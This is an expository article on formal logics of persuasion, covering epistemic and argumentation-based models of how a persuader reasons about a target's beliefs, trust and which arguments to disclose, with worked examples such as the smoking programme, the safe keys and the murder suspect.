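# Formal logics of persuasion: how a persuader reasons about a target's beliefs

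## What a logic of persuasion represents

Formal logics of persuasion are mathematical systems that describe how one agent, the persuader, can change what another agent, the target, believes or does by choosing what to say. Either agent may be a person or a computer program. The persuasion goal is the claim or action that the persuader wants the target to accept. The systems borrow from epistemic logic, which studies reasoning about knowledge and belief, and from formal argumentation, which studies how arguments defeat and defend one another. They add the persuader's model of the target, which the persuader uses to work out what to say.

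Suppose a health adviser wants two students, Nadia and Owen, to join a programme for giving up smoking. Nadia believes that without cigarettes she will become anxious about her studies, eat less and lose too much weight. Owen believes that he will eat more while studying, gain weight and become anxious about that. The adviser tells them both that the programme includes free yoga classes, which relieve stress. This answers Nadia's worry, which starts with stress, so she joins. Owen stays away because his worry starts with eating more, which yoga doesn't address. An offer of a healthy-eating course might have persuaded him. The example is adapted from *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021), in which the adviser talks to a single student who won't explain their reluctance, and must guess from the conversation which of the two worries is behind it.

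A system that reproduces this case needs three parts: a model of what the target believes, which may be wrong or uncertain; a rule for how an utterance changes that model; and a test of whether the target accepts the persuasion goal after the utterance. Hunter's *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* uses much the same parts for dialogues in which only the persuader, a computer system, presents arguments. The system keeps a model of its user, updates it during the dialogue, and uses it to choose the next move. The persuader can run the test only on the model, so an adviser who assumes that Owen shares Nadia's beliefs will wrongly predict that the yoga argument will persuade him.

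The test must also suit persuasion in particular, not just debate in general. Budzynska (2009), in *Reasoning, Argumentation and Persuasion*, distinguishes the two by their aims. Dialectical argument aims to resolve a conflict of opinion, so it succeeds whichever side wins. Rhetorical argument aims to influence the receiver, so it succeeds for a speaker only when that speaker's own claim wins. Every rhetorical success is therefore also a dialectical one, but the converse is false, because a persuader who loses an argument fairly has helped to settle the question without persuading anyone of their claim.

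### Belief, and belief about belief

The most common formal account of belief uses possible situations, which logicians call possible worlds. An agent who lacks information considers several situations possible, and believes whatever is true in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who cares whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. That makes four situations: both animals, hen only, dog only, and neither. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears the hen clucking, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. She therefore considers two situations possible, "both animals" and "hen only". There is a hen in both, so she believes that there is a hen. There is a dog in only one, so she neither believes that there is a dog nor believes that there is none.

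The formal definition has two ingredients beyond the situations themselves. A relation R links each situation w to the situations that the agent considers possible when w is the actual one. An operator B, with a subscript for the agent, stands for "believes that". Writing t for the target, the definition runs:

Bₜ φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every situation w′ that Rₜ links to w.

If R links every situation to itself, the agent always considers the actual situation possible, so whatever the agent "believes" is true. This requirement suits knowledge, but logics of belief drop it so that an agent can be wrong. For example, Zoe might consider only situations with a dog in the yard possible when there is no dog there.

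Because Bₜ φ is itself a formula, another operator can go in front of it. With p for the persuader, Bₚ Bₜ φ means that the persuader believes that the target believes φ. It is true if, in every situation that the persuader considers possible, φ holds in all the situations that the target considers possible there. This nesting is the simplest model of a target. Suppose Zoe's neighbour wants her to feed the hens, which she will do only if she believes that there is no dog. The neighbour considers two situations possible. In one, Zoe has ruled the dog out; in the other, she is unsure. Then Bₚ Bₜ ¬dog is false (¬ means "not") because of the second situation, and the neighbour has a reason to speak. A persuader who is uncertain about the target's beliefs considers several situations possible in which those beliefs differ, and one who is mistaken about them has a relation that leaves out the actual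 situation. The neighbour's own belief about the dog can also differ from the belief attributed to Zoe. Bₚ dog and Bₚ Bₜ ¬dog are both true if the neighbour believes that there is a dog and that Zoe believes there is none.

The rule for utterances can be equally simple. Epistemic logicians write [φ!]ψ for "if φ is truthfully announced to everybody, then after the announcement ψ is the case". They compute the effect by deleting every situation where φ is false. When the neighbour says that there is no dog, this deletes "both animals" and leaves "hen only". Zoe now believes that there is no dog, so [¬dog!] Bₜ ¬dog is true. The example now has all three parts, with nested belief as the model, deletion as the rule, and a formula as the test.

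The announcement operator is still a poor theory of persuasion. It covers only true announcements, and the target cannot doubt them. It also fails when the target is mistaken. If Zoe wrongly believes that there is a dog, every situation she considers possible contains one, so announcing that there is no dog deletes them all. Belief is defined as truth in every situation the agent considers possible, and every formula is trivially true throughout an empty collection. Zoe therefore ends up believing everything, including that there is a dog and that there is none. Persuaders routinely try to change mistaken beliefs, and deletion alone cannot represent this. Models of this kind also idealise reasoning, because an agent who believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ always believes ψ. Zoe would learn nothing from an argument that only drew out the consequences of what she already accepted, whereas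 real targets often need somebody to draw them out.

### Arguments that attack one another

The other common model of a target contains arguments in place of situations. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed to ignore what arguments are made of and to keep only the pattern of conflict among them. A Dung argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation specifying which argument attacks which. Given the framework, each argument receives one of three labels:

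- An argument is *in* when every argument that attacks it is out.
- It is *out* when at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- It is *undecided* when neither condition settles the matter.

Suppose c attacks b and b attacks a. Nothing attacks c, so it trivially meets the condition for *in*. Since c is in and attacks b, b is out. The only attacker of a is b, which is out, so a is in, and c is said to defend or reinstate a. Without c, b would have no attacker and would be in, so a would be out.

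The students fit this pattern. Let a be the adviser's argument for joining the programme, b Nadia's worry about stress, and c the reply about yoga. Before the adviser mentions yoga, Nadia has only a and b, and she rejects a because b attacks it. Adding c, which attacks b, makes her accept a again. Owen has a different objection to a, b\*, which c does not attack, so adding c changes nothing for him. Two other students, Ines and Karl, share Nadia's worry but also hold an argument d, that exams leave no free hour for yoga. For Ines, d attacks c, but c does not attack d. For Karl, c and d attack each other, because he thinks the classes might save him as much time as they take.

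| Student | Arguments held besides a | Label of a before c | Label of a after c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | b | out | in |
| Owen | b\* | out | out |
| Ines | b and d; d attacks c | out | out |
| Karl | b and d; c and d attack each other | out | undecided |

Karl's row in the table depends on which labelling is used. When c and d attack each other, the conditions permit three labellings: one with c in and d out, one with d in and c out, and one with both undecided. The *grounded* labelling leaves as many arguments undecided as the conditions allow, which gives the "undecided" in the table. A *preferred* labelling has as many arguments in as the conditions allow, and Karl's framework has two of these, one with c and a in and one with d and b in. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, gives an argument a justification status based on its labels across such labellings. Using preferred labellings,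 an argument is justified if all of them label it in, overruled if none do, and defensible otherwise. For Karl, a has moved from overruled to defensible. A persuader may aim for a particular status. A defensible case for yoga may be enough to get a student to attend, while a claim about medical safety probably needs to be justified.

A persuader who uses frameworks this way computes the labels on the arguments that the target has, or that the persuader thinks the target has. Prakken describes the target in the same terms, saying that each agent evaluates an incoming argument by how it fits with the framework the agent can generate internally, so an argument's persuasive force depends on the listener.

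Hadoux and colleagues, who build persuasion software, raise a serious objection to reading the labels as a prediction. Dung's conditions describe what an agent ought to accept, given certain arguments and attacks. Hadoux and colleagues keep his graphs but drop his labels, because people in a conversation are free to hold opinions that don't satisfy those conditions. They cite empirical studies in which the labels matched people's judgements rather badly. Their model instead gives each argument a degree of belief, and it also represents the target's concerns, meaning what matters to that person. For example, two passers-by may both believe that a hospital charity funds cancer research and hearing equipment, but one of them, a professor, may give money only because of the research.

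### Public commitments and private beliefs

A third tradition leaves the target's mind alone and regulates the conversation. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher on argumentation and law, set out its common structure in two reviews. A dialogue system, as Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, defines it, has a protocol that fixes which moves are legal at each point, effect rules that fix what each move does, and outcome rules that fix who wins. The usual moves are to claim a proposition, to ask why it holds, to give reasons for it, to concede it, to retract it, and to ask the other party's opinion of it. (Researchers later built a platform for testing language models on rules of this kind.)

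The effect rules specify how each move changes the participants' commitment sets. A participant's commitment set contains the propositions that the participant currently stands behind in public. Claiming or conceding φ adds φ to the speaker's set, retracting φ removes it, and giving reasons for φ adds at least those reasons. Asking why does not change any commitment set.

Prakken's running example is a quarrel between Paul and Olga about whether Paul's car is safe. Paul claims that it is, and when Olga asks why, he answers that it has an airbag. Olga concedes this but claims that the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers wrote this but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Argumentation theorists call his reply an undercutter, since it attacks the step from the report to the conclusion rather than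 the conclusion itself. Olga then gives a different reason, that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul retracts his claim.

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* lists the commitments Paul and Olga are left with. Paul's include the airbag, the newspaper report and the unreliability of newspapers. Olga's include the airbag, the report, the high top speed and the claim that the car is not safe. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the proponent of a claim wins when everyone on both sides has it as a commitment, and the opponent wins when nobody does. "The car is safe" is now in neither set, so Olga wins. Yet nothing in Paul's set implies that the car is dangerous, and he may be as confident in the car as he was before he withdrew the claim.

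Prakken deliberately assumes no relation between what participants publicly commit to and what they believe. His 2006 review gives the example of an accused who defends his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Many protocols make the legality of a move independent of anyone's beliefs, which has the practical advantage that an observer can check every move from the transcript. The drawback is visible in the system Prakken published in 2005, which labels each move in the dialogue "in" or "out". A move is out if some reply to it is in, and the proponent is ahead as long as the opening claim is in. Speakers may argue from premises they do not believe, and Prakken acknowledges that they can therefore lie and can put off losing simply by continuing to attack. The rules determine who won, but the commitment sets do not show whether anyone was convinced, because that depends on what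 the participants believe.

In 2003, Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud wrote beliefs into the rules by letting participants concede a claim only if they can construct an argument for it from their own beliefs and the other side's commitments. Prakken gives an example where this rule goes wrong. Suppose White believes q and "if q then p", while Black believes that q is false. When White claims p, the claim becomes one of White's commitments, so Black can construct the trivial argument "p, therefore p", and has no argument for the opposite. Black must then concede p just because White asserted it. If White had needed to state its only real reason for p, Black's belief about q would have undermined that reason. Prakken suggests that agents should either reason only from their own beliefs and commitments or take into account how reliable the other speaker is. Either remedy again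 raises the question of how readily the particular target takes another's word.

### True, honest and non-deceptive

Once a logic separates belief from public statement, it needs separate definitions of "true", "honest" and "non-deceptive", which people blur together in everyday speech. A statement is true when it matches the facts, whatever anyone believes. A speaker asserts it honestly when they believe it. A speaker is non-deceptive when they do not deliberately bring the target to believe something the speaker takes to be false, whether by lying or by any other means.

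The last two are easy to confuse, and logicians have formally defined lying and deception partly to distinguish them. Suppose the adviser knows that the yoga classes are full until summer. If the adviser tells Nadia "The programme includes free yoga classes", the assertion is honest, because it is true and the adviser believes it. It is also deceptive if the adviser says it so that Nadia will expect a place next week.

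Selective speech need not go that far. In another exchange between Paul and Olga, which Prakken uses in the 2018 chapter, Paul believes q because he believes p, and believes p because he believes r. He offers Olga only "q, since p", hoping that she will grant p so that he need not defend r. Olga asks for his reason for p, and Paul honestly gives r. She refutes r using something he does not know, and he withdraws both r and q. Paul believed everything he said and was not trying to make Olga believe anything false. But if Olga had been more trusting and willing to grant whatever she could not refute, she would have accepted p at once, and q with it, even though their combined information did not support q.

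## Arguments as actions that change degrees of belief

The belief operator B can describe a target only as believing a claim, rejecting it or being unsure. A single argument often shifts the target's belief too little to move them from one of these states to another, and a persuader choosing between arguments needs to know how large each shift would be. In 2008 the philosopher Katarzyna Budzyńska and the computer scientist Magdalena Kacprzak published AGn, the Logic of Actions and Graded Beliefs. It measures belief by counting the situations an agent considers possible, and it treats an argument as an action with results, like opening a door.

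### Counting situations

In *Modeling Persuasiveness*, Budzyńska, Kacprzak and Rembelski (2008) explain the counting with a conversation about a friend's summer holiday. Ann thinks the friend is in Italy, Spain or Peru. Paul wants her to believe that the friend is in Alaska. He says the friend told him about cheap trips to Alaska, and Ann adds Alaska as a fourth possibility. Then Paul reminds her that the friend likes unusual places, so she rules out Italy and Spain. When he adds that the friend spent a month in Peru last year, Ann rules out Peru too, because the friend wouldn't visit the same place twice.

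AGn describes each stage using an operator with two numbers. The formula M!^{d₁,d₂}_i α is true when agent i considers exactly d₂ situations possible and α holds in exactly d₁ of them. If α is "he is in Alaska", Ann moves from M!^{0,3} to M!^{1,4}, then to M!^{1,2} and finally to M!^{1,1}. The fraction of possible situations in which α holds therefore rises from 0 to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Under the operator B, Ann would go from rejecting the claim to being unsure, stay unsure after Paul's second argument, and then believe the claim, so the second argument would appear to have no effect.

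The two-number operator abbreviates a formula built from the basic operator M^k_i α, which is true when α holds in more than k of the situations that i considers possible. "Exactly k" means more than k − 1 but not more than k. Another operator, B^k_i α, is true when α fails in at most k of those situations. B^0_i is therefore the ordinary belief operator, which requires α to hold in all of them.

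A second kind of formula describes the effects of actions. If P is a sequence of actions, ◇(j:P)M!^{d₁,d₂}_i α is true when, after at least one possible outcome of j performing P, i considers d₂ situations possible and α holds in d₁ of them. With □ in place of ◇, this must be true after every possible outcome. In the holiday example, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are Paul's three arguments, ◇(Paul: a₁; a₂; a₃)M!^{1,1}_Ann α is true.

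An AGn model specifies which states each action can lead to when a given agent performs it. The modeller writes these entries, including the one that makes Ann drop Italy when she hears that her friend likes unusual places, and the logic does not explain them. The logic can be used to derive the effect of a series of arguments from these entries, and the order can matter. If Paul had left the Alaska story until last, and his other arguments had still removed the same countries, Ann would have run out of possible situations before he mentioned Alaska.

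Because an argument is just an action with results, physical deeds can count as persuasion too. *Logic for reasoning about components of persuasive actions*, which appeared in 2009|

One formal model describes a persuasive action by its content, its goal and the means of sending it. In an example that Budzyńska and Kacprzak borrow for a 2011 chapter in Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric, Mary asks a man cooking shrimp whether they need curry, and he refuses to add any. She then climbs a step-stool, searches the top shelves and hands him a can of curry powder, and he gives in. Only the means change between the two attempts, so a modeller can attribute the different result to them.

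### General laws and particular cases

Budzyńska and Kacprzak gave AGn a set of axioms and inference rules. They proved that this system is sound, meaning that every formula it can derive is true in every model, and complete, meaning that it can derive every formula that is true in every model. For instance, the system can derive that if α holds in exactly one of an agent's four situations, then "not α" holds in exactly three, because this is true in every model. The proof covers the original language, so adding new operators requires a new proof.

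The claim that Paul can convince Ann is true in some models and false in others, so it is not a law of this kind. Budzyńska, Kacprzak and Paweł Rembelski wrote a program called Perseus to check such claims. Given a model, one of its states and a formula, Perseus determines whether the formula is true in that state. This is ordinary model checking, which engineers use to test software. Perseus can also take a formula containing a question mark and search for the values that make the formula true. An example in *Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric* has two agents who must heat their surroundings when the temperature falls below 10°C, which neither can do alone. The persuader, p, believes to degree 3/4 that the temperature is below 10°C, and the target, t, believes this to degree 1/4.

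| Question | Expression given to Perseus |
|---|---|
| How strongly may the target believe that it is cold after the persuader performs P? | ◇(p:P)M!^{?,?}_t cold |
| Which arguments may make the target certain? | ◇(p:?)M!^{4,4}_t cold |
| Who may make the target certain by performing P? | ◇(?:P)M!^{4,4}_t cold |

Perseus finds the degree of belief by counting situations, and finds who can persuade the target by trying each agent in turn. To find which arguments work, it builds an automaton, a compact graph of all the successful sequences of arguments. In the example, telling the target that one of its thermometers is too close to a heater always raises its belief to 3/4. Moving the thermometer may raise it to 4/4.

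Some formulas describe a persuader who misjudges the target. For example, ◇(p:P)[M!^{4,4}_p(M!^{3,4}_t cold) ∧ ¬M!^{3,4}_t cold] is true when P may leave the persuader certain that the target believes the claim to degree 3/4 when the target does not. Because M! specifies an exact degree, the formula also covers a target who believes the claim to degree 4/4 and is more convinced than the persuader thinks. A modeller who wants only the case where the target is less convinced must add that the claim holds in at most two of the target's four situations. Another formula describes the opposite mistake, in which the persuader is certain that P will fail when it would succeed, and so may never try it.

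These answers depend on the entries in the model. *Using Perseus System for Modelling Epistemic Interactions* (Kacprzak, 2010) applies Perseus to a puzzle in which agents work out facts about the hats they are wearing. A correct solution is good evidence that the program computes properly, but not that people change their minds as a model stipulates.

### Ann, John and the five keys

Counting is awkward when only the ratio matters, because M!^{1,2}, M!^{2,4} and M!^{3,6} all describe belief to degree 1/2, and a question about "degree 1/2" would need a separate formula for each. In *Changing Probabilistic Beliefs in Persuasion*, Budzyńska and Kacprzak (2010) therefore switched to probabilistic dynamic epistemic logic, which Barteld Kooi published in 2003. In Kooi's logic, each agent assigns probabilities to situations. After an announcement of α, the agent drops the situations where α is false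 and divides the probability of each remaining one by the old probability of α, so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

In their example, the persuader is another Ann and the target is John. Two of five keys, numbered 1 to 5, together open a safe. Ann holds keys 1, 2 and 4, and John holds 3 and 5, which are the right pair. Ann knows this, but John knows only who holds which keys. He considers all ten possible pairs equally likely, so he gives probability 1/10 to "I hold the right pair".

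Ann wants key 3 and offers key 2 for it. To justify the swap, she falsely tells John that the safe needs one odd and one even key. Before she speaks, John gives this claim probability 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs combine one of the two even keys with one of the three odd keys. If he believes her, he rules out the other four pairs, and the probability of each remaining pair rises from 1/10 to (1/10) ÷ (6/10) = 1/6.

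In Kooi's logic, John must accept whatever Ann announces unless he already gave it probability 0. Announcements also have no named speaker, so a speaker's reputation cannot affect how he responds. Budzyńska and Kacprzak fix both problems by writing [j:α] for "after j announces α" and adding a trust function T, which assigns 0, 1/2 or 1 to each pair of agents. If T(John, Ann) is 1, John updates on what Ann says. If it is 1/2, he ignores her. If it is 0, he takes her for a liar and updates on the opposite.

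| John's trust in Ann | Pairs he still considers | Probability of "one odd, one even" | Probability that he holds the right pair, before the swap | The same, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 6/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

With full trust, John rules out the pair he is holding, 3 and 5, because both are odd. The swap would give him 2 and 5, one of the six mixed pairs, so it seems to raise his chance of opening the safe from 0 to 1/6, which is also better than the 1/10 he started with. In fact, he gives up a pair that works for one that doesn't. With no trust, he keeps only the four pairs that are both odd or both even. He then gives his own keys probability 1/4 and correctly expects the swap to reduce his chance to 0.

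Ann's persuasion counts as a success in the first row although her claim is false, because the formula [Ann: odd-even](P_John(odd-even) = 1) tests only what John believes afterwards. Budzyńska and Kacprzak deliberately make the effect of a verbal action independent of its truth, since persuaders may be insincere or badly informed. A modeller can add "and the claim is false" to a formula, but whether Ann lied also depends on what she believed and intended.

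The probabilities don't determine whether John agrees to the swap, either. In the paper's description, he agrees if he trusts Ann and refuses if he thinks she lies. He also agrees if he is indifferent to her, although the swap then leaves his chances unchanged. The formal model treats the swap as an action by Ann that moves the keys. Kooi's logic has no such actions, so the paper takes them from AGn. Deriving John's consent would require some account of what he wants and how he chooses.

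### How much trust, and on what subject

Ann can still manipulate John's beliefs when he completely distrusts her. If she knows that he always believes the opposite of what she tells him, she can announce that the safe needs two odd keys or two even ones. John will conclude that it needs one of each, which is what she wanted him to believe. Of the three trust values, only 1/2 prevents her announcements from changing his beliefs.

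In this model, though, Ann can't be unsure how much John trusts her. The trust function has the same value in every situation, so no agent can be mistaken about it. Budzyńska, Kacprzak and Rembelski (2010) extended Perseus to answer questions about updates that depend on trust. To represent a persuader's uncertainty about that trust, the model would need a function whose value could differ between situations.

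*Trust-based belief change*, by Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, later let trust vary in this way, and also by subject and degree. In its example, Bill is unsure whether a stock will rise. On a scale from 0 to 5, his trust in Mary's judgement that it will rise is 3, and his trust in Jack's is 1. If both tell him that it will rise, and he uses the paper's "additive policy", he believes it to degree 4.

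The choice of policy matters more when the advisers disagree. Suppose Bill also trusts Mary to degree 3 if she predicts that the stock will not rise, and she does so before Jack predicts that it will. Under the additive policy, the last trusted speaker always prevails, so Bill believes to degree 1 that the stock will rise. Under the compensatory policy, Jack's prediction only weakens Bill's belief in Mary's, and Bill still believes to degree 2 that the stock will not rise. A persuader with little credibility would therefore want to speak last if the target follows the additive policy, but would gain much less by doing so if the target follows the compensatory one. Logicians are still working on how trust and announcements combine. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) gives a sound and complete system that covers both, with a model-checking algorithm.

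### Persuading a target who is already certain

Suppose John trusts Ann completely and has accepted her claim about odd and even keys. She then tells him the opposite, that both keys must be odd or both even. John gives this probability 0, and Kooi's rule would require dividing by 0. Kooi's logic avoids this by leaving the probabilities unchanged, so John ignores the correction even though he trusts Ann. Similarly, a target ignores any claim they are certain is false, and no announcement can make the target doubt a claim they are certain is true.

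The update leaves John's probabilities unchanged but, oddly, deletes every situation he considers possible. By the ordinary belief operator he now believes everything, as Zoe did, even though his probability for Ann's correction is still 0. Budzyńska and Kacprzak see no philosophical reason for the rule, which mainly keeps the system and its completeness proof simple.

Their repair allows an update to bring back situations that the target had excluded. When Ann corrects herself, John drops the six mixed pairs and brings back the other four. He now gives her new claim probability 1, and if the four pairs are equally likely, he gives his own keys probability 1/4. The authors admit that in general it may be hard to determine which situations should return and with what probabilities. The example with the keys is easy because the ten pairs are fixed from the start. In the holiday example, nothing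 in Ann's initial beliefs pointed to Alaska, and the modeller had to supply it.

Probability theorists have met the same difficulty, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) lists the best-known ways around it. One takes conditional probability as basic, so that "the probability of β given α" can have a value even when α has probability 0. Another gives the excluded situations infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. A third uses a ranked list of probability assignments, turning to a lower one when those above it rule out the new information. John's first assignment might give 1/6 to each mixed pair, and his second 1/4 to each of the others. Ann's correction would then move him to the second assignment, with the same result as the repair. A persuader therefore can't predict the effect of an argument from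 the target's present beliefs alone, because two people who are equally certain may have different beliefs to fall back on.

Lorini and colleagues get a similar effect by ranking situations from normal to exceptional. A speaker whom the target trusts on a subject can overturn even the target's firm beliefs about it. The speaker still cannot overturn knowledge, because in their logic an agent cannot trust somebody's judgement on a claim the agent knows to be false.

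A persuader may also want only to create doubt. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) introduces "hedged" public announcements that something might be false. Such an announcement adds possibilities without removing any. If Ann told a convinced John only that her rule might be wrong, he would still consider the mixed pairs possible, along with at least one other pair. Paul's opening remark about Alaska worked in much the same way, by adding a possibility that his later arguments could build on.

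### Strategies when the target answers back

So far the persuader has chosen the whole sequence of actions. In a dialogue the target also moves, so a sequence that would win may never take place. Suppose Paul plans to claim that his car is safe, wait for Olga to ask why, and then mention the airbag. Olga may instead claim that the car isn't safe, and then the plan no longer applies. Paul needs a strategy, meaning a rule that gives him a legal move whenever it is his turn.

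*A logic for strategies in persuasion dialogue games* (2012) adds strategies to AGn, using operators from Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which describes what agents can bring about regardless of what others do. The formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ true U win(i) means that agent i has a strategy that guarantees an eventual win. The goal after U can also be a belief or a public commitment of the other party, so a persuader can check whether a strategy secures conviction or only a concession.

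Formalizing the persuader's goal takes some care. The 2011 chapter includes a formula that is true when the persuader has a strategy that wins whenever the dialogue terminates. A strategy that kept the dialogue going forever would satisfy this formula, because the dialogue would never terminate without a win. Prakken's 2005 system has a similar loophole.

A persuader often cannot guarantee a win, because under some protocols an opponent can avoid losing by asking "why?" after every claim. The logic therefore has a weaker operator for strategies that give some chance of success, and another that measures that chance. If following a strategy can result in k₂ different dialogues and the persuader reaches the goal in k₁ of them, the degree of success is k₁/k₂. The measure is undefined when these numbers are infinite.

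That fraction counts every dialogue equally. A strategy that wins in nine dialogues out of ten has degree 0.9, but it will usually fail if the target nearly always gives the reply that leads to the tenth. A strategy with degree 0.6 may then be better, and to find that out the persuader has to estimate how this target tends to reply.

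## Choosing which arguments to disclose to a hearer

In the graded logics, the modeller enters the effect of each argument by hand. A persuader who uses argumentation frameworks can calculate it, because the labels on the target's arguments follow from which arguments the target has and which of them attack which. But targets rarely list their arguments in advance. In *Persuasive Argumentation and Epistemic Attitudes* (2019), Proietti and Yuste-Ginel combined Dung's frameworks with epistemic logic to describe a persuader who hasn't been told the target's arguments. Earlier researchers had mostly treated persuasion as a debating game, in which the players either know all of each other's arguments or pay no attention to them. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel object that a real speaker decides what to disclose by considering which arguments the hearer already has.

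### Persuasion as a change of status

The account starts with one framework containing every argument relevant to an issue a and all the attacks among those arguments. The persuader, agent 1, and the target, agent 2, each have some of the arguments, including a. Each evaluates a using only their own arguments and the attacks among them.

The evaluation gives a its justification status. Prakken's version of this idea has three values and uses preferred labellings. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel adopt a finer one from Yining Wu and Martin Caminada. It collects the labels that a receives across all *complete* labellings, meaning all labellings that satisfy Dung's conditions:

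JS(a) = {L(a) : L is a complete labelling}

Karl's framework has three labellings. One labels argument a in, one labels it out and one labels it undecided, so for him JS(a) = {in, out, undecided}. The table ranks the six possible statuses from highest to lowest, with the two borderline ones tied.

| Status of a | JS(a) | A framework that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong acceptance | {in} | Nothing attacks a |
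| Weak acceptance | {in, undecided} | b attacks a; c and d attack b and each other |
| Determined borderline | {undecided} | a, b and c attack one another in a circle |
| Undetermined borderline | {in, out, undecided} | a and b attack each other |
| Weak rejection | {out, undecided} | b and c attack a and each other |
| Strong rejection | {out} | b attacks a; nothing attacks b |

JS(a) cannot be empty, because every framework has at least one complete labelling. It also cannot be {in, out}, because if one complete labelling labels a as in and another labels it as out, a third labels it as undecided.

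A target may accept a claim only weakly when two witnesses contradict each other. Let a be the claim that a suspect is innocent, and b the argument that he was near the crime scene. One witness places him in a distant town (c), and the other places him in a different distant town (d). Accepting either witness defeats b and puts a in, but a cautious labelling that accepts neither leaves a undecided. On Prakken's scale a is justified, since both preferred labellings put it in, but by the definition used here the target accepts it only weakly.

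Now suppose the persuader discloses a set B of their own arguments. The target's set of arguments grows from A₂ to A₂ ∪ B, and B is persuasive if, in this larger set,

JS₂(a) = goal

where goal is the status that the persuader wants a to have for the target. It may be any of the six, so the definition also covers persuaders who want the target to reject a or to be left in doubt.

Under this equation, persuasion succeeds only if the target gives a exactly the status the persuader wants. A persuader who aims for weak acceptance therefore fails if the target ends up strongly accepting a. If a already has the desired status for the target, disclosing nothing counts as persuasive.

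Some goals cannot be achieved whatever the persuader discloses. If the attacks contain no cycles, there is exactly one complete labelling, and it leaves no argument undecided. The target then either strongly accepts or strongly rejects a, so a persuader cannot merely raise doubt about it.

### Persuasive in fact and persuasive in the speaker's eyes

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel illustrate the choice of arguments with a murder suspect who wants a detective to strongly accept that he is innocent (a). Witnesses saw him near the scene with a bloody knife (b). He could reply to b that he has an identical twin who is a known criminal (c), or that he works at a nearby butcher's (d). But the twin was in Venice that night (f), and the butcher fired the suspect a week ago (e). The suspect has all six arguments, while the detective has only a, b and e.

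Mentioning the twin would work, because the detective doesn't know about Venice and so has no answer to c. Mentioning the butcher's would fail, because she can answer with e. The suspect wrongly believes that she hasn't heard about his dismissal, so he thinks both replies are equally good.

The logic represents his mistake using possible situations, each of which specifies the arguments that each agent has. A set of arguments is persuasive *from the persuader's perspective* if disclosing it would give JS₂(a) = goal in every situation that the persuader considers possible. The butcher's alibi meets this condition but fails in the actual situation. This can happen because a persuader who merely has beliefs may not consider the actual situation possible. A persuader with knowledge always does, so any set that is persuasive from that persuader's perspective also succeeds in fact.

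With the attacks just described, the suspect could still save himself by mentioning the twin after mentioning the butcher's, although the paper also claims that his mistake would be irreparable. The detective would then have a, b, c, d and e. She would label e in and d out, but nothing she has attacks c, so c would be in, b out and a in. The failed alibi makes no difference, because an argument that is out cannot defeat anything. A real detective would probably trust the suspect less after catching him out, but the model does not represent trust. He would ruin his case for good only by disclosing f. The detective could then defeat both replies, and he could not take f back, because disclosure only adds arguments.

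### An example with five arguments

The next example is made up and extends the case of the students who might join a programme for giving up smoking. As before, a is the argument for joining, b is the worry about stress, c is the reply that the programme includes yoga, and d is the objection that exams leave no free hour for it. A new argument, e, is that each yoga class lasts only fifteen minutes. Each argument from b to e attacks the one before it.

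The adviser has all five arguments and wants the student to strongly accept a. The student has a and b. The adviser doesn't know whether the student also has d, so the adviser considers two situations possible.

| Arguments disclosed | Label of a if she lacks d | Label of a if she has d |
|---|---|---|
| None | out | out |
| c | in | out |
| e | out | out |
| c and e | in | in |
| c, d and e | in | in |

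Disclosing c alone works only if she lacks d, so it is not persuasive from the adviser's perspective, though it may be persuasive in fact. Disclosing e alone is useless, since nothing then attacks her worry about stress. Disclosing c and e together works whether or not she has d, so the adviser can be sure it will succeed.

The last row shows that the adviser would do no harm here by answering an objection the student may never have thought of. The answer might put the objection into her head, but she would receive the answer too.

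If the adviser didn't have e, no set would work in both situations. Mentioning the yoga might still be worth a try, but the definition provides no way to rank sets that work in only some situations, so the adviser would need probabilities to compare them.

### The logic of disclosure

In the formal language, ownsᵢ(a) is true when agent i has argument a, and □ᵢφ is true when i believes φ, or knows it if the model is one of knowledge. The adviser's uncertainty is ¬□₁owns₂(d) ∧ ¬□₁¬owns₂(d). Two axioms govern what agents believe about who has which arguments:

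- ownsᵢ(a) → □ᵢownsᵢ(a)
- ¬ownsᵢ(a) → □ᵢ¬ownsⱼ(a)

The first is that an agent who has an argument believes that they have it. The second is that an agent who lacks an argument believes that nobody else has it either.

The formula [+a]φ is true when φ holds after the persuader discloses a. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel define this in terms of a simpler operator, [a!], which adds a to both agents' arguments in every situation. Their axioms for the two operators are as follows, with ⊤ standing for a formula that is always true:

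- [+a]φ ↔ (owns₁(a) → [a!]φ) ∧ (¬owns₁(a) → φ)
- [a!]ownsᵢ(a) ↔ ⊤
- [a!]ownsᵢ(b) ↔ ownsᵢ(b), if b is a different argument from a
- [a!]¬φ ↔ ¬[a!]φ
- [a!](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ [a!]φ ∧ [a!]ψ
- [a!]□ᵢφ ↔ □ᵢ[a!]φ

The top line means that a disclosure has an effect only if the persuader has the argument. The others move [a!] inwards until it disappears. For example, [c!]□₁owns₂(d) is true if the adviser believes, after the student hears c, that she has d. The last axiom turns this formula into □₁[c!]owns₂(d), and the third turns that into □₁owns₂(d). The adviser will believe that the student has d afterwards only if they believed it before, so mentioning the yoga doesn't reveal whether she has the objection. But the adviser can see that the student has heard about the fifteen-minute classes, so [e!]□₁owns₂(e) reduces to □₁⊤, which is always true.

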